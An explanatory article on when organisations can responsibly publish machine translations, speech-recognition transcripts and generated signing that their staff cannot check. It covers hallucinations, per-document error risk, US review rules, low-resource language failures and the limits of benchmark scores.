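# Deploying AI translations, signing and transcripts that the deployer cannot check

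## What it means to publish output you cannot check

Machine translation, speech recognition and text-to-sign generation convert a message from one language or form to another, such as an English notice into Somali, a conversation into a written record, or an announcement into signing for deaf viewers. Early machine translation mainly supported professional translators or covered narrow subjects. Today anyone with an internet connection can use it, and hospitals, government offices and companies give machine output to patients, claimants and customers, sometimes when nobody on the staff can read it. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 2,520 public service professionals in the UK, a third of whom had used machine translation at work, mostly in health and social care. Formal training was uncommon, and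 many relied on personal devices and free public tools.

The deployer is the person or organisation that provides such output to the people who will use it. The deployer chooses the system, pays for it and is responsible for the result, but if the output is wrong, usually only the people using it are in a position to notice. The source is the text or speech that goes into the system, and the target is the language or form that comes out.

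In most everyday machine translation, such as running a foreign news site through a translator, the reader knows that a machine did the work and bears the risk of misunderstanding the text. Zouhar and Bojar (2019), in *Outbound Translation User Interface Ptakopět*, call this gisting and contrast it with outbound translation, where the author has to produce a correct message in a language the author does not know, for example when filling in a foreign web form. Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021), in *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, add that such an author needs both a good translation and some reason to believe it is good. A deployer has the same problem on a larger scale, and its readers often have less information, because a multilingual website may not disclose that a machine translated it and may not show the original.

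### Three cases

The simplest case is a deployer who does not know the language. Suppose a county health office publishes a vaccination notice in Dinka, a language of South Sudan. Dinka is a low-resource language, meaning one with little digital text or speech from which a system can learn. The office's staff can read the English version but not the Dinka. They can still check whether the date and phone number match and whether a paragraph is missing, and they can paste the text into another program.

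Signed output is even harder to check. A hearing manager who has never learned a sign language does not know what a well-formed sentence in it looks like, and has no numerals to spot or text to paste. Facial expression carries part of the grammar, and *Diverse Signer Avatars with Manual and Non-Manual Feature Modelling* (2025) notes that models which generate body positions often fail to capture it. Someone new to signing would see the hands move smoothly and not notice that anything was missing.

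With a transcript, the deployer can read every word but may no longer have the source to check it against. Suppose a clinic uses an ambient scribe, a system that records a consultation and drafts the medical note from it. The clinic then deletes the recording. The doctor can judge whether the note is clear, consistent and medically plausible. But if it reads "no chest pain" and the patient in fact reported some, the doctor cannot detect the error from the note alone. Hiring a better linguist would not help, because the only other evidence is the memories of the people in the room, and those fade. Output in a language the deployer doesn't know can still be properly checked for as long as the office keeps the original, though the check may be slow and expensive.

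### How the systems produce their output

A machine translation system learns from parallel sentences, that is, sentences in one language matched with human translations in another. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Machine Translation*, describe the standard design, which has two parts. An encoder converts the source sentence into an internal numerical representation, h. A decoder then writes the target one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Each new token depends on h and on the tokens already written:

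next token = decoder(h, token 1, …, token t)

Training adjusts the system to give high probability to the human translation, given the source. General-purpose language models, which now do a growing share of translation, also write token by token. Each word depends on the source, through h, and on the words before it. This matters to a deployer because the preceding words can keep a sentence coherent even when its link to the source is weak.

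According to *Automatic Speech Recognition* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), speech recognition software cuts the sound into frames ten milliseconds apart, turns each frame into numbers, and passes them to an encoder and a decoder like those used for translation. Whisper, OpenAI's widely used recogniser, works this way. Accuracy depends heavily on who is talking to whom. The chapter gives rough error rates from 2023–24 of 1.4% of words for clearly recorded audiobooks, 11% for business meetings and 25.5% for dinner parties recorded with distant microphones, so an error rate from one setting is a poor guide to another.

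Text-to-sign software uses one of two methods. The older method rewrites the sentence as glosses, which are written labels for signs, then looks up a stored movement for each gloss in a sign dictionary and joins the movements together. *Meaningful Pose-Based Sign Language Evaluation* (Jiang, Leong and colleagues, 2025) points out that this method is still competitive and practical because the dictionaries already exist. The newer method generates a sequence of body positions directly from the text. *SignFLIP* (An, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that represents a signer as 69 points on the hands, body and face, predicts how long the signing should last, and then generates all the frames in a single pass. During development, the fingers tended to drift towards an average position, and the team had to add training penalties to stop it. This kind of fault can make it unclear which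 sign is meant, even when the movement looks natural.

### Why fluency is no evidence of adequacy

Translators and engineers judge output on fluency and adequacy. Fluency is how natural the output reads or looks, regardless of its meaning. Adequacy, also called faithfulness, is how well the output keeps the meaning of the source. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, stress that the two need different evidence. A person can assess fluency largely from the target text alone, but needs both the source and the target to assess adequacy.

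A system might translate a pharmacy label that reads "one tablet twice a day" into a sentence that means "two tablets once a day". Nothing in the translated sentence would show that it was wrong, because it is grammatical and idiomatic, and pharmacists print it on other boxes every day. The daily total is the same, so a patient who counted the tablets against the length of the course would find no discrepancy. That patient would take a double dose in the morning and nothing at night. This hardly matters with some drugs, but with others it is a serious error, meaning one that could lead the reader to a harmful action or deprive them of a right or benefit.

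Fluency is only weak evidence that a translation preserves the meaning of its source. Garbled output is a bad sign, and it is common in low-resource languages, but a system that produces good sentences will also produce them when it gets the meaning wrong. Gain and colleagues note that the fluent output of modern systems can conceal omissions, reversals and additions that appear only on comparison with the source. A deployer who doesn't know the output language cannot use even garbled output as a warning, since someone who reads no Dinka cannot tell good Dinka from nonsense.

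Readers may not catch the translation errors that deployers miss. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a related test with 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington. Each visitor saw four short Spanish messages with English translations, two of them faulty, and chose which of two pictures showed the place described. One Spanish message was about stepping on letters and signs in many languages. The English version began "Write letters and signs", which suggested a wall of sticky notes when the right answer was a decorated floor. Visitors with no Spanish failed to detect errors of any kind, including clumsy English that other English speakers had identified when the team prepared the material. Visitors with some Spanish noticed the clumsy English but missed the errors in meaning. Only highly proficient visitors, 36 of the 452, detected both.

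The museum task was low-stakes and the team had planted the errors, so its numbers are not a reliable guide to how people would handle a hospital discharge letter, which a patient might read more carefully. But the visitors could see the Spanish source, which readers of a published translation usually can't. Xiao and colleagues conclude that not knowing how to evaluate the translations was a bigger problem for the visitors than believing them. *Fluency Over Adequacy*, an earlier pilot by Martindale and Carpuat (2018), found that people reacted more strongly to fluency errors than to adequacy errors, so readers who are cautious may still doubt the wrong sentences.

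People can check a translation when they already know what it should contain. *Machine Translation in the Wild* (2026) looks at users of the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu who tested its translation button on artificial codes and symbols they chose themselves. They could check these translations directly because they knew what to expect. With everyday text in a language they barely knew, they had no expected answer and were likely to accept the output by default. Similarly, a newly diagnosed patient cannot check translated instructions for tablets the way someone who has taken them for years can.

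A deployer who had a trusted human version of a notice, called a reference, would simply publish it rather than use it to check the machine's output. References are useful for testing a system beforehand on other texts, but even there they need care, because a reference is only one acceptable rendering. Gain and colleagues give the sentence "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", which leaves open whose proposal it was. If the human translator had to choose and picked Mohan, a machine version that refers to Ravi's proposal differs from the reference without being unfaithful to the source.

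A hallucination is a failure of adequacy in which the output contains content that has no basis in the source. *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) treats hallucinations as unusual in machine translation generally, but how often they occur depends on the language. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) found that they were common when language models translated Dinka and Kanuri into English, and in many cases the output for an entire set of medical conversations was invented. Some hallucinations were random, some were on the right topic but otherwise unrelated to the sentence, and some added content to a translation of the sentence. The last kind is probably the hardest to catch, because most of the output is correct.

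In speech recognition, the equivalent is fluent text unrelated to the speech. *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (Sayed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) treats this as one result of a broader failure in which the audio no longer adequately guides the transcript. The failure is clearest with silence, for which the correct transcript is empty. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an experiment by Barański and colleagues in which one version of Whisper produced text for 40.3% of recordings without speech, often stock phrases like those in subtitles. It also cites Koenecke and colleagues, who found unsupported content in about 1% of Whisper's transcriptions of real speech; roughly 38% of those cases included something potentially harmful or misleading. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) argues that a plausible sentence over silence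 is worse than an error message, because no later step in the process can distinguish it from a real one. A person would also need the audio to tell the difference.

### Where a deployer can look for evidence

A deployer who cannot compare source and target directly has four sources of evidence, and they fail in different ways.

One way to check the output is to convert it back into a form the deployer can read. Text can be translated back into the source language and compared with the original, and signing can be turned into text by a model. If a pharmacy label has been mistranslated as "two tablets once a day", an accurate back-translation will make the mistake obvious. But a mismatch may come from an error in either the original translation or the back-translation, and a match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the return system may have hidden a bad translation by guessing the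 usual phrase. A clinic can already read a transcribed medical note, but needs the recording to check it.

Another machine can also assess the output. Quality estimation means scoring an output automatically by comparing it with the source, without a reference. In principle, this gives the deployer an assessment based on both texts, which they otherwise lack, but they cannot check the score either. The score is useful only if people who know the language have already tested the scoring system on that language and that kind of text. The scoring system may also share the mistakes of the system it scores if both learned from the same scarce material.

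Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, tested two kinds of help in an experiment. They asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish to imagine passing COVID-19 guidance to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. For each of 20 translations, participants decided whether it was safe to share or needed a bilingual's review, first unaided and then with one form of help. Some participants got a back-translation, or a table of questions with answers drawn from the original and from the back-translation. Others got a machine's assessment, as highlighted errors or a short written explanation. The task resembles the deployer's decision because participants could ask for review when they could not tell whether a translation was safe.

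People who can read the output provide the most direct evidence. A qualified reviewer has tested competence in both languages and in the subject matter, and can judge adequacy by comparing the translation with the source. A speaker of the target language who sees only the translation can report that it reads well, but the pharmacy label would pass that check. Testing competence matters because most of the museum visitors knew some Spanish, and it did not protect them from errors in meaning. Reviewers cost money, disagree with one another, and are very hard to find for some languages. If a note's recording no longer exists, an outside reviewer has nothing to compare the note with, and only the patient and doctor can check it.

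Finally, the deployer can watch for complaints, confused phone calls, missed appointments and patients' requests to correct their notes after release. This is the only evidence of how the published output works for its readers, and it can expose errors that every earlier check missed, as it did with US disaster-aid papers in Alaska Native languages. It comes too late for people who have already acted on the text. It also depends on a reader noticing the error, guessing that the publisher is at fault and knowing whom to tell. A lack of complaints doesn't show that a translation is good, because readers may have given up on a poor one before reading far enough to complain.

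## Deciding whether machine output may be used at all

Complaints reach a deployer only after people have acted on a bad translation, so the deployer has to decide beforehand whether a machine should produce the text at all. The deployer can decide this without knowing the target language, because the decision depends on the source text, who will read the output, and what those readers would get otherwise.

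### Stakes and reliance

A deployer can start by asking, for each sentence in the source, what a reader might do if the translation dropped it, reversed its meaning or changed a number. This works better than grading a document by its subject, because a routine document can contain a line that would be dangerous to mistranslate. Most of a letter about an operation may concern parking and which entrance to use. But if an instruction to stop taking a blood thinner five days before surgery is translated as "continue", the patient could bleed badly.

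It also matters whether the reader can notice an error and ask about it. Someone given a strange sentence at a reception desk can point at it and look puzzled, but someone reading a leaflet at home has nobody to ask. Conversation is still an imperfect safeguard, because people may not voice their doubts to the person they are talking to. Mehandru, Robertson and Salehi (2022), in *Reliable and Safe Use of Machine Translation in Medical Settings*, interviewed 20 US clinicians, who described patients telling the doctor that they understood the plan and then expressing doubts to a nurse. Some clinicians had learned to test a patient's understanding instead of relying on a yes.

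Some harm can be undone, such as a bus fare wasted because of a wrong closing time, but someone who misses an appeal deadline may lose the appeal. *A Survey-Based Analysis About Consequential Risk of Errors and Ethical Complexities* (Wang, 2025) describes a UK Home Office questionnaire for refugees that had more than 50 questions and required answers in English. The Home Office recommended online translation tools to people who found this difficult, and warned that it might treat a claim as withdrawn if the form was not returned within 20 working days. An applicant who followed this advice could unknowingly submit a mistranslated account of their own persecution, and might later have to explain why it differed from what they said at interview.

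Finally, the deployer should work out what readers would get if it didn't provide machine output. They might get nothing, but a hospital might be able to reach a telephone interpreter within ten minutes, get a translator within days, or use a leaflet that someone translated properly last year. Mehandru and colleagues mention phrase-based apps, which limit users to sentences that professionals have already translated. Readers may also machine-translate the English text on their own phones. They would then be using the translation to get the gist, and would still have the original to show to somebody.

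The answers place a text on two axes, stakes and reliance. Stakes are how bad and how permanent the harm from an error could be, and reliance is how much of the communication depends on the machine. A visitor who uses an app to find the X-ray department relies on it heavily, but an error is unlikely to do much harm. A dosing leaflet that no bilingual person has read combines high stakes with high reliance, and a deployer should normally refuse to publish it. Having a qualified reviewer check the leaflet lowers the reliance but not the stakes.

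Deployers can usually reduce reliance more than they can reduce the stakes. The hospital could have a person translate the line about the blood thinner and use the machine for the line about parking. Running the text through another translation program lowers reliance much less, because the two programs may make the same mistake. Stakes and reliance can also change during a conversation. A patient who began by asking for directions may mention chest pain, and staff need to know to put the phone down and call an interpreter when that happens.

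### From errors per sentence to risk per document

Vendors and researchers tend to report errors per sentence, but patients receive whole documents. The best-known figures for medical text come from Khoong and colleagues (2019), who tested Google Translate on emergency department discharge instructions. Mehandru and colleagues report that 8% of the Spanish translations and 19% of the Chinese in that study were inaccurate, and that 2% of the Spanish and 8% of the Chinese could have caused clinically significant harm.

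A 2% rate sounds tolerable until the sentences add up. If each sentence has a probability p of containing a potentially harmful error, and errors occur independently, the probability that a document of n sentences contains at least one is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For 20 sentences, this gives about a 33% chance of at least one potentially harmful error in Spanish (1 − 0.98^20) and about 81% in Chinese (1 − 0.92^20). If an emergency department sent 50 Spanish-speaking patients home each week with unchecked instructions of this length, about 17 would receive a potentially harmful error, on average. Fewer would be harmed, since some would notice the mistake, ignore the sheet or already know what to do.

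These rates are for a 2019 version of one product in two widely spoken languages. Translation software has improved since, so they may not describe a system a hospital buys today. Accuracy may also be far lower in other languages. Mehandru and colleagues cite a study in which only 45% of common medical phrases were translated correctly in two African languages. No single current rate could replace the old ones, because the rate depends on the system, the language and the kind of text. The table shows what different rates would mean for documents of different lengths.

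| Harmful errors per sentence | 5 sentences | 20 sentences | 50 sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 2% | 10% | 22% |
| 2% (Spanish, 2019) | 10% | 33% | 64% |
| 8% (Chinese, 2019) | 34% | 81% | 98% |

A system with a quarter of the 2019 Spanish system's error rate would still make a potentially harmful error in about 10% of 20-sentence documents. Reducing that to 1% would require an error rate of about one in 2,000 sentences, and a deployer would need to test thousands of sentences to be confident that a system had achieved it.

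The independence assumption is probably wrong. Errors are likely to cluster, because a document full of abbreviations or unusual drug names gives the system trouble throughout. Clustering concentrates harmful errors in fewer documents without changing the average number per document, which is n × p, or 0.4 for the Spanish instructions and 1.6 for the Chinese. If each affected document contained four harmful errors, 10% of the Spanish documents and 40% of the Chinese would be affected. If every sentence in an affected document were harmful, the proportions would fall to 2% and 8%. The 33% and 81% are therefore likely to be overestimates, but by how much depends on the degree of clustering, which can't be worked out from the sentence rates.

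When errors cluster, checking can be easier, because a reviewer who samples a few sentences from a very bad document will probably find a mistake. But the average can then be good even when one group of patients, perhaps everyone in the kidney clinic, gets mostly unusable instructions.

Errors also cluster when a translation is reused. If a clinic translates one leaflet and prints 5,000 copies, any error reaches all 5,000 readers. But the clinic only has to pay for one review, so a leaflet that stays in use is usually a poor candidate for unchecked machine translation. A consent form is a worse candidate because it is just as reusable and people sign it.

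### When the law requires a human reviewer

US health law is unusually specific on this point. The rule, 45 CFR 92.201, implements section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes, and broadly it applies to providers and insurers that receive federal money. The text in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation in any of these circumstances:

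- the text is critical to the person's rights, benefits or meaningful access
- accuracy is essential
- the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language

An English-speaking administrator can apply all these tests, because they concern the source and its purpose. The section sets no error rate below which a hospital may skip the review, so buying a better system doesn't remove the duty. According to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*, when the health department proposed the rule, it accepted that machine translation had become more accurate but found that every study it reviewed showed error rates too high for deployment.

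In an emergency that threatens someone's safety, the rule lets staff temporarily use an unqualified adult, or even a child, to interpret speech until a qualified interpreter arrives and confirms what they said. The section contains no matching exception for written machine translation. It is also unclear how far the rule covers newer tools, since the department defined machine translation as text-based, and Mondaq's *AI in healthcare translation and interpretive services* argues that the framework neither clearly includes nor clearly excludes AI. A hospital that buys a speaking AI interpreter would be unwise to treat this ambiguity as permission, because the same section requires it to offer a qualified interpreter whenever interpretation is required. Signing avatars and medical notes raise separate duties.

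The requirement to review machine translation was still in the federal code on 20 July 2026, but the law around it has been weakening. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a final rule under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. Under that rule, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) stopped using disparate impact, a policy's unequal effects on different groups, to identify discrimination. The review requirement is explicit and doesn't depend on a patient proving unequal effects, but patients may find it harder to challenge poor language services that it doesn't cover.

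Federal agencies work under different instructions. The Office of the Attorney General's *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (2025), a memo on the order that made English the official language, encouraged agencies to consider "responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine translation" to save money. It also asked them to translate mission-critical information accurately and to add a note that the English version is authoritative. It does not require human review. The note may protect the agency in a dispute, but it does little to help readers who cannot read the English version.

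A newer memo goes further. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026), the Attorney General directed agencies on 22 October 2026 to do business only in English and end multilingual assistance unless the law requires it. The Justice Department published the memo on 12 November and is taking comments until 11 January 2027, but agencies are already using it to review their programmes.

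Hospitals and local health offices should not read these memos as releasing them from their own duties. The National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* points out that the executive order and the 2025 memo apply only to federal agencies and do not change the obligations of organisations that receive federal funds. Federal agencies have more freedom partly because courts have given it to them. The 2025 memo relies on cases such as *Soberal-Perez v. Heckler* (1983), in which a federal appeals court held that English-only forms and instructions for disability benefits did not violate the Constitution. A claimant who wants a translation, or a check on one, therefore usually needs to cite a specific statute or regulation.

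Wang describes the inquest in England into the death of Awaab Ishak, a two-year-old whose mother had limited English. A doctor admitted using Google Translate to tell the family to take Awaab to hospital if he struggled to breathe again, although a telephone interpreting service was available. The coroner found that the family should have received clear instructions through an appropriate translator. The doctor had no good way to tell whether the family had understood, and a qualified interpreter could have helped to find out. Wang doesn't establish that the software mistranslated the instruction.

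Many British staff make such choices with little guidance. In the UK survey of public service professionals, 72% of respondents had never heard machine translation mentioned in workplace training, although 15% said their employer recommended it. Wang also searched Google for guidelines in 2024 and 2025 and found mostly advice from translation companies on choosing and using their tools. Searching for a single phrase could easily miss a regulation like the American one, so the results are better evidence of what a busy manager would find than of what guidance exists.

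### Imperfect access against none

The case for allowing unchecked output is that the alternative is often worse. Clinicians interviewed by Mehandru and colleagues sometimes could not get an interpreter because of the hour, the budget or the patient's dialect, and some had to reschedule the appointment or manage as best they could. Failures of human language services can also be deadly. Wang cites a BBC investigation that found interpreting problems contributed to at least 80 cases in England between 2018 and 2022 in which babies died or suffered serious brain injuries. A rule that requires machine translation to match an ideal interpreter will sometimes leave patients less safe, because the real alternative may be a nurse using gestures.

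Critics can reply that the deployer often created the shortage. If a free tool seems to solve the language problem, a manager has less reason to pay for translators, so none will be available the next year either. Mehandru and colleagues cite a 2013 survey in which almost a third of local health departments had used machine translation for written materials because they had no budget for professionals. This result could support either side, because the survey doesn't distinguish departments that would otherwise have published nothing from those that might have found the money. The 2025 Justice Department memo gives the critics firmer support. In it, the department suggests that agencies spend what they save on translation on English teaching, but doesn't suggest spending it on reviewing the machine's output.

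A bad translation can also be worse than none. A Spanish speaker who receives a letter in English knows that they don't understand it and may take it to a neighbour, but if they receive a fluent Spanish translation with the wrong dose, they have no reason to ask. Visible errors can make readers distrust the sender. In 2020 the Australian government used Google Translate for COVID-19 messages, and the Chinese version of "Information in your language" read roughly as "Use your language supplied information". Wang reports fears that migrants would lose trust in the authorities' handling of the pandemic, which would also affect how they read later messages, even correctly translated ones.

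A strict review requirement could easily reduce the amount of translated material if nobody has a duty to translate. If an agency may publish in English only, but must pay a reviewer whenever it publishes in Somali, the cheapest lawful choice is to publish only in English. The US health rule avoids much of this problem because it combines the review requirement with a duty to provide meaningful access.

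The critics are mostly right about texts that can wait. A leaflet that will sit in a rack for two years isn't urgent, and a clinic that has no money to check it has made a budget decision. But when delay is dangerous, the defenders are mostly right, because refusing machine output can do more harm than an error would. Deployers can limit the budget problem by ordering a human version when they release the machine one and setting a date to take the unchecked version down.

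### Three texts

Suppose a library wants to post its holiday hours in six languages. It can use machine translation, because an error would only mean a wasted trip, and readers could ask at the desk or look at the English notice beside it. A member of staff should check that the days are in the same order, that the numerals match, and that any conversion between 12-hour and 24-hour time is correct. The notice should be labeled as a machine translation. A clinic should be more careful. Its hours arguably affect patients' access to care, which could trigger the review requirement, and its notice may also say where to go when the clinic is closed. An error in that line can be fatal, so a qualified translator should translate it once, and the clinic can reuse it for years.

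A Chinese-speaking patient is leaving an emergency department at 2 a.m. with 20 sentences of discharge instructions about a new heart drug. An error could kill the patient, who will be at home and unable to ask questions. In the United States, the text needs review because accuracy is essential, the language is technical, and the patient's access to care depends on it. The hospital may use a machine to draft the translation, but should not hand it over unchecked. If no translator can review it that night, a qualified interpreter can go through the instructions by telephone while the patient repeats back the doses and warning signs. The reviewed text can follow in the morning. For common conditions, the hospital should already have translated sheets on which staff fill in only the drug, dose and date.

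**An evacuation order.** A wildfire has changed direction, and a county emergency office has ten minutes to tell people to leave. An error could kill people, and nobody will have time to ask questions. The stakes are the highest of the three cases, but unchecked output is also easiest to justify here, because without it some residents will get no usable warning. At the 2019 Chinese rate, a five-sentence order would have about a one-in-three chance of containing a potentially harmful error. That rate comes from discharge instructions and applies only roughly to evacuation orders, but even so, most translations would be usable. The worst outcome is an error that sends people towards the fire, so the office should write short, literal sentences, check every road number and place name against the English, and publish both versions with a map. A bilingual person should then read the order as soon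 as one can be found, and the office should send a correction if necessary.

The office could have avoided most of this risk by having professionals translate a few standard orders before the fire season, with gaps for the place, the road and the time. The translators would need to design the gaps carefully, because place names change form in some languages. During a fire, staff who can't read the language would only have to fill in names and numbers that they can check themselves.

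## Finding out whether a system can handle the language

A deployer cannot use error rates for Spanish or Chinese to predict how well a system will handle Dinka or Tigrinya. The same program can work well in one language and be nearly useless in another, and its menu lists both without indicating the difference.

### Why systems fail in low-resource languages

Translation systems learn from parallel sentences, and small languages have few of them. In *A Research-Based Guide*, Ortega and Church (2023) offer companies a loose rule that a language with fewer than about 300,000 parallel sentences is low-resource and one with more than 3 million is high-resource. The subject matter of the sentences is also important. They mention a case in which biblical text was poor preparation for translating magazine articles. Training text that is mostly scripture may not contain a word for "antibiotic",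 for example.

In *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages* (2025), Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues used Google Translate to translate health texts into Amharic and Tigrinya, two related languages of the Horn of Africa. In Tigrinya, "antibiotic" repeatedly became "insecticide", so one patient would have read that they were going home with oral insecticide. In Amharic, a gauze dressing became a gasoline cloth, and a plan to "wean down this medication" became a plan to cut off breasts. Medical terms caused most of the errors the team rated high-risk or life-threatening. Omissions could be just as dangerous, as when the program dropped "amoxicillin" from an instruction to take 500 mg twice a day.

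Much of the text that exists for small languages comes from automatic web crawls, and a lot of it is wrong. For *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021), 51 volunteers labelled up to 100 random lines from each of 205 single-language collections in five public datasets. In 15 collections, the sample contained no correct sentences. In one faulty pair, the matching software had joined "A map of the arrondissements of Paris" with a Kongo sentence meaning that Paris is the capital of France, presumably because both are about Paris.

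A dataset's average quality can hide poor quality in its smaller languages. In CCAligned, one of the five datasets audited, 54% of sentence pairs were correct when the team weighted languages by size, but only 29% when every language counted equally. The audit is five years old and concentrated on the smallest collections, so its figures don't describe today's training data as a whole.

Some of the training text was in the wrong language. Crawlers assign each page a language based on clues such as its web address and on language-identification software, which makes more mistakes with small languages. A system trained on Amharic text labelled as Tigrinya may produce Amharic when someone asks for Tigrinya. The two languages share a script, so an English-speaking administrator wouldn't notice the error. Running identification software on the output will catch gross failures, but it may repeat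 the mistakes that similar software made when labelling the training text.

Even a correct language label can cover several varieties. Eurac Research's *Greenland* explains that the official language, Kalaallisut, comes from the west coast and has limited mutual intelligibility with Tunumiisut, spoken in the east, and Inuktun, spoken in the far north. If the training text mixes varieties or spelling systems, the output may mix them too, sometimes within a sentence.

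Invented content is a particular risk when the low-resource language is the source, because a decoder that has learned English well can produce a smooth sentence even when the encoder has captured little of the original. This is probably why the translations of the Dinka medical conversations described earlier were made up. For a clinic that translates patients' messages into English, the main risk is therefore invented content that reads fluently. If the clinic translates leaflets out of English, it is more likely to get wrong words, missing words or the wrong language.

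### How unchecked translations become training data

Machine translations can end up in the training data, and Greenlandic is a well-documented example. This begins when someone who cannot read the language machine-translates an encyclopedia article and publishes it. *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* explains why the Wikimedia Language Committee decided in September 2025 to close that edition. Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlanders had contributed in two decades. Experimental translators, and later Google Translate, had frequently produced nonsense, which a single administrator with academic training in the language had to find and delete. According to Eurac Research, many pages looked like plausible Greenlandic to outsiders but were unreadable or wrong.

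A crawler then collects the pages. Their web address marks them as Greenlandic, and language identification software is likely to classify them the same way because the text resembles Greenlandic. Wikipedia can be one of the largest bodies of online text in a small language, so these pages may be a large part of what the crawler collects.

Next, a developer trains a system on the collection, where nothing distinguishes words a machine invented from words speakers use. People use the new system to write more pages, and the next crawler collects those too.

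The damage depends on how much good text the language already has online. If it has 20,000 good sentences and someone adds 60,000 bad ones, three-quarters of the collection is bad. The same 60,000 sentences would make no noticeable difference to English.

The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. The Wikimedia decision documents the bad pages, and Kreutzer and colleagues found that crawlers pass bad text on to developers. Eurac Research describes the whole loop as fact, but gives no measurement of how much worse any Greenlandic system became. Developers can also leave out a source they know is bad.

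Holwerda (2026), in *“AI” translations are ruining Wikipedia*, quotes a 404 Media report that Wikipedia's editors restricted a number of contributors who were paid to translate articles with AI, after finding hallucinations in the results. A health office that posts unchecked Dinka on its website also adds to the supply of AI-translated text, and in a language with so little text a few hundred pages could matter. This is another reason to take the unchecked version down once a human translation exists.

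### What a benchmark score measures

Developers usually report quality as a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of source sentences with human translations for comparison. FLORES, which is widely used for small languages, has about 3,000 English sentences from Wikimedia's news, travel and children's book sites, with professional translations into some 200 languages. *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (Ticona and Anastasopoulos, 2026) uses another benchmark, TICO-19, which contains COVID-19 material from Wikipedia, medical papers, news reports and charities.

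The best-known score, BLEU, measures how many of the machine's words and short word sequences also appear in the reference:

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the machine's single words that occur in the reference, p₂ is the same share for two-word sequences, and so on up to p₄. B is a penalty for short output. It equals e^(1 − r/c) when the output's word count, c, is smaller than the reference's, r, and 1 otherwise. People usually multiply the result by 100.

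BLEU can score a translation that could harm a baby higher than a correct one. If the reference translation is "Do not take this medicine if you are pregnant", a machine translation that omits "not" scores 77, while "If you are pregnant, avoid this medicine" scores 37. BLEU is meant for whole collections rather than single sentences, but using it that way doesn't solve the problem, because a few reversed warnings barely change the overall score.

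A deployer's texts may also be harder than the benchmark's, which are mostly edited prose. A discharge sheet is full of drug names, abbreviations and half-sentences. Nigatu and colleagues tested 500 sentences in each of two languages, half from World Health Organization (WHO) material and half from a Boston hospital's discharge summaries. The Amharic translations of the WHO material had a BLEU score of 47.8, which most engineers would consider good. But across both languages, native speakers judged 38.5% of the WHO translations and 46.6% of the discharge translations inadequate, with a physician checking their labels.

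The gap was wider for the worst errors. Among the inadequate Amharic translations, 7.75% of those from discharge summaries carried a life-threatening risk, compared with only one sentence from the general material. The team chose sentences to show a variety of errors, so a hospital may not see these exact rates, and the difference between the two kinds of text is more informative than either figure.

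A benchmark can also become less reliable once it is on the web, because its sentences can end up in training data. A system may then score well on those sentences without translating anything else better.

A vendor's claim to "support" a language is weaker evidence than any of these scores, because it means only that the product accepts the language and returns some output. Google Translate supports Tigrinya but has mistranslated antibiotics as insecticide. CCAligned provides data for 137 languages but tests translation quality on only six, all European.

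### Current results by language

The newest general-purpose models are much better than their predecessors in some small languages, but results remain uneven. GPT-5.5 at its high setting averaged 0.82 on a difficult set of translations in *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark from August. The table shows how far individual languages differ from such averages.

| Model and setting | Maltese | Tigrinya | Kinyarwanda | Quechua | Fijian |
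| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, high | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.4, high | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4, medium | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, thinking | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

Switching GPT-5.4 from its high setting to medium barely affects its Maltese score but lowers its Fijian score by 0.12. GPT-5.5 is slightly worse in Fijian than GPT-5.4 at the same setting. A deployer therefore needs results for the exact version and setting it will use, and cannot assume that an upgrade will help.

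Dedicated translation programs are often still the better choice. In *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, Google's system had the highest scores for most languages, both into and out of English. But GPT-5.4 did best into Burmese and Kinyarwanda, and both GPT-5.4 and Gemini beat Google and Microsoft from Ethiopian Tigrinya into English. Some systems scored below 5 BLEU from English into the weakest languages, including Dinka. A hospital with Tigrinya-speaking patients might reasonably try a general-purpose model first, but these scores don't count harmful errors, so the hospital would still have to check how the model translates words such as "antibiotic".

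*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) tests models by translating text through a sequence of languages and back. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 91.0 on sequences of well-resourced languages and 75.4 on sequences of African and South American languages, where the next-best model, Qwen3.5-397B, scored 43.7. The gap between the two groups of languages is hard to dismiss, although a single translation would probably be better than these scores suggest because errors accumulate at each step.

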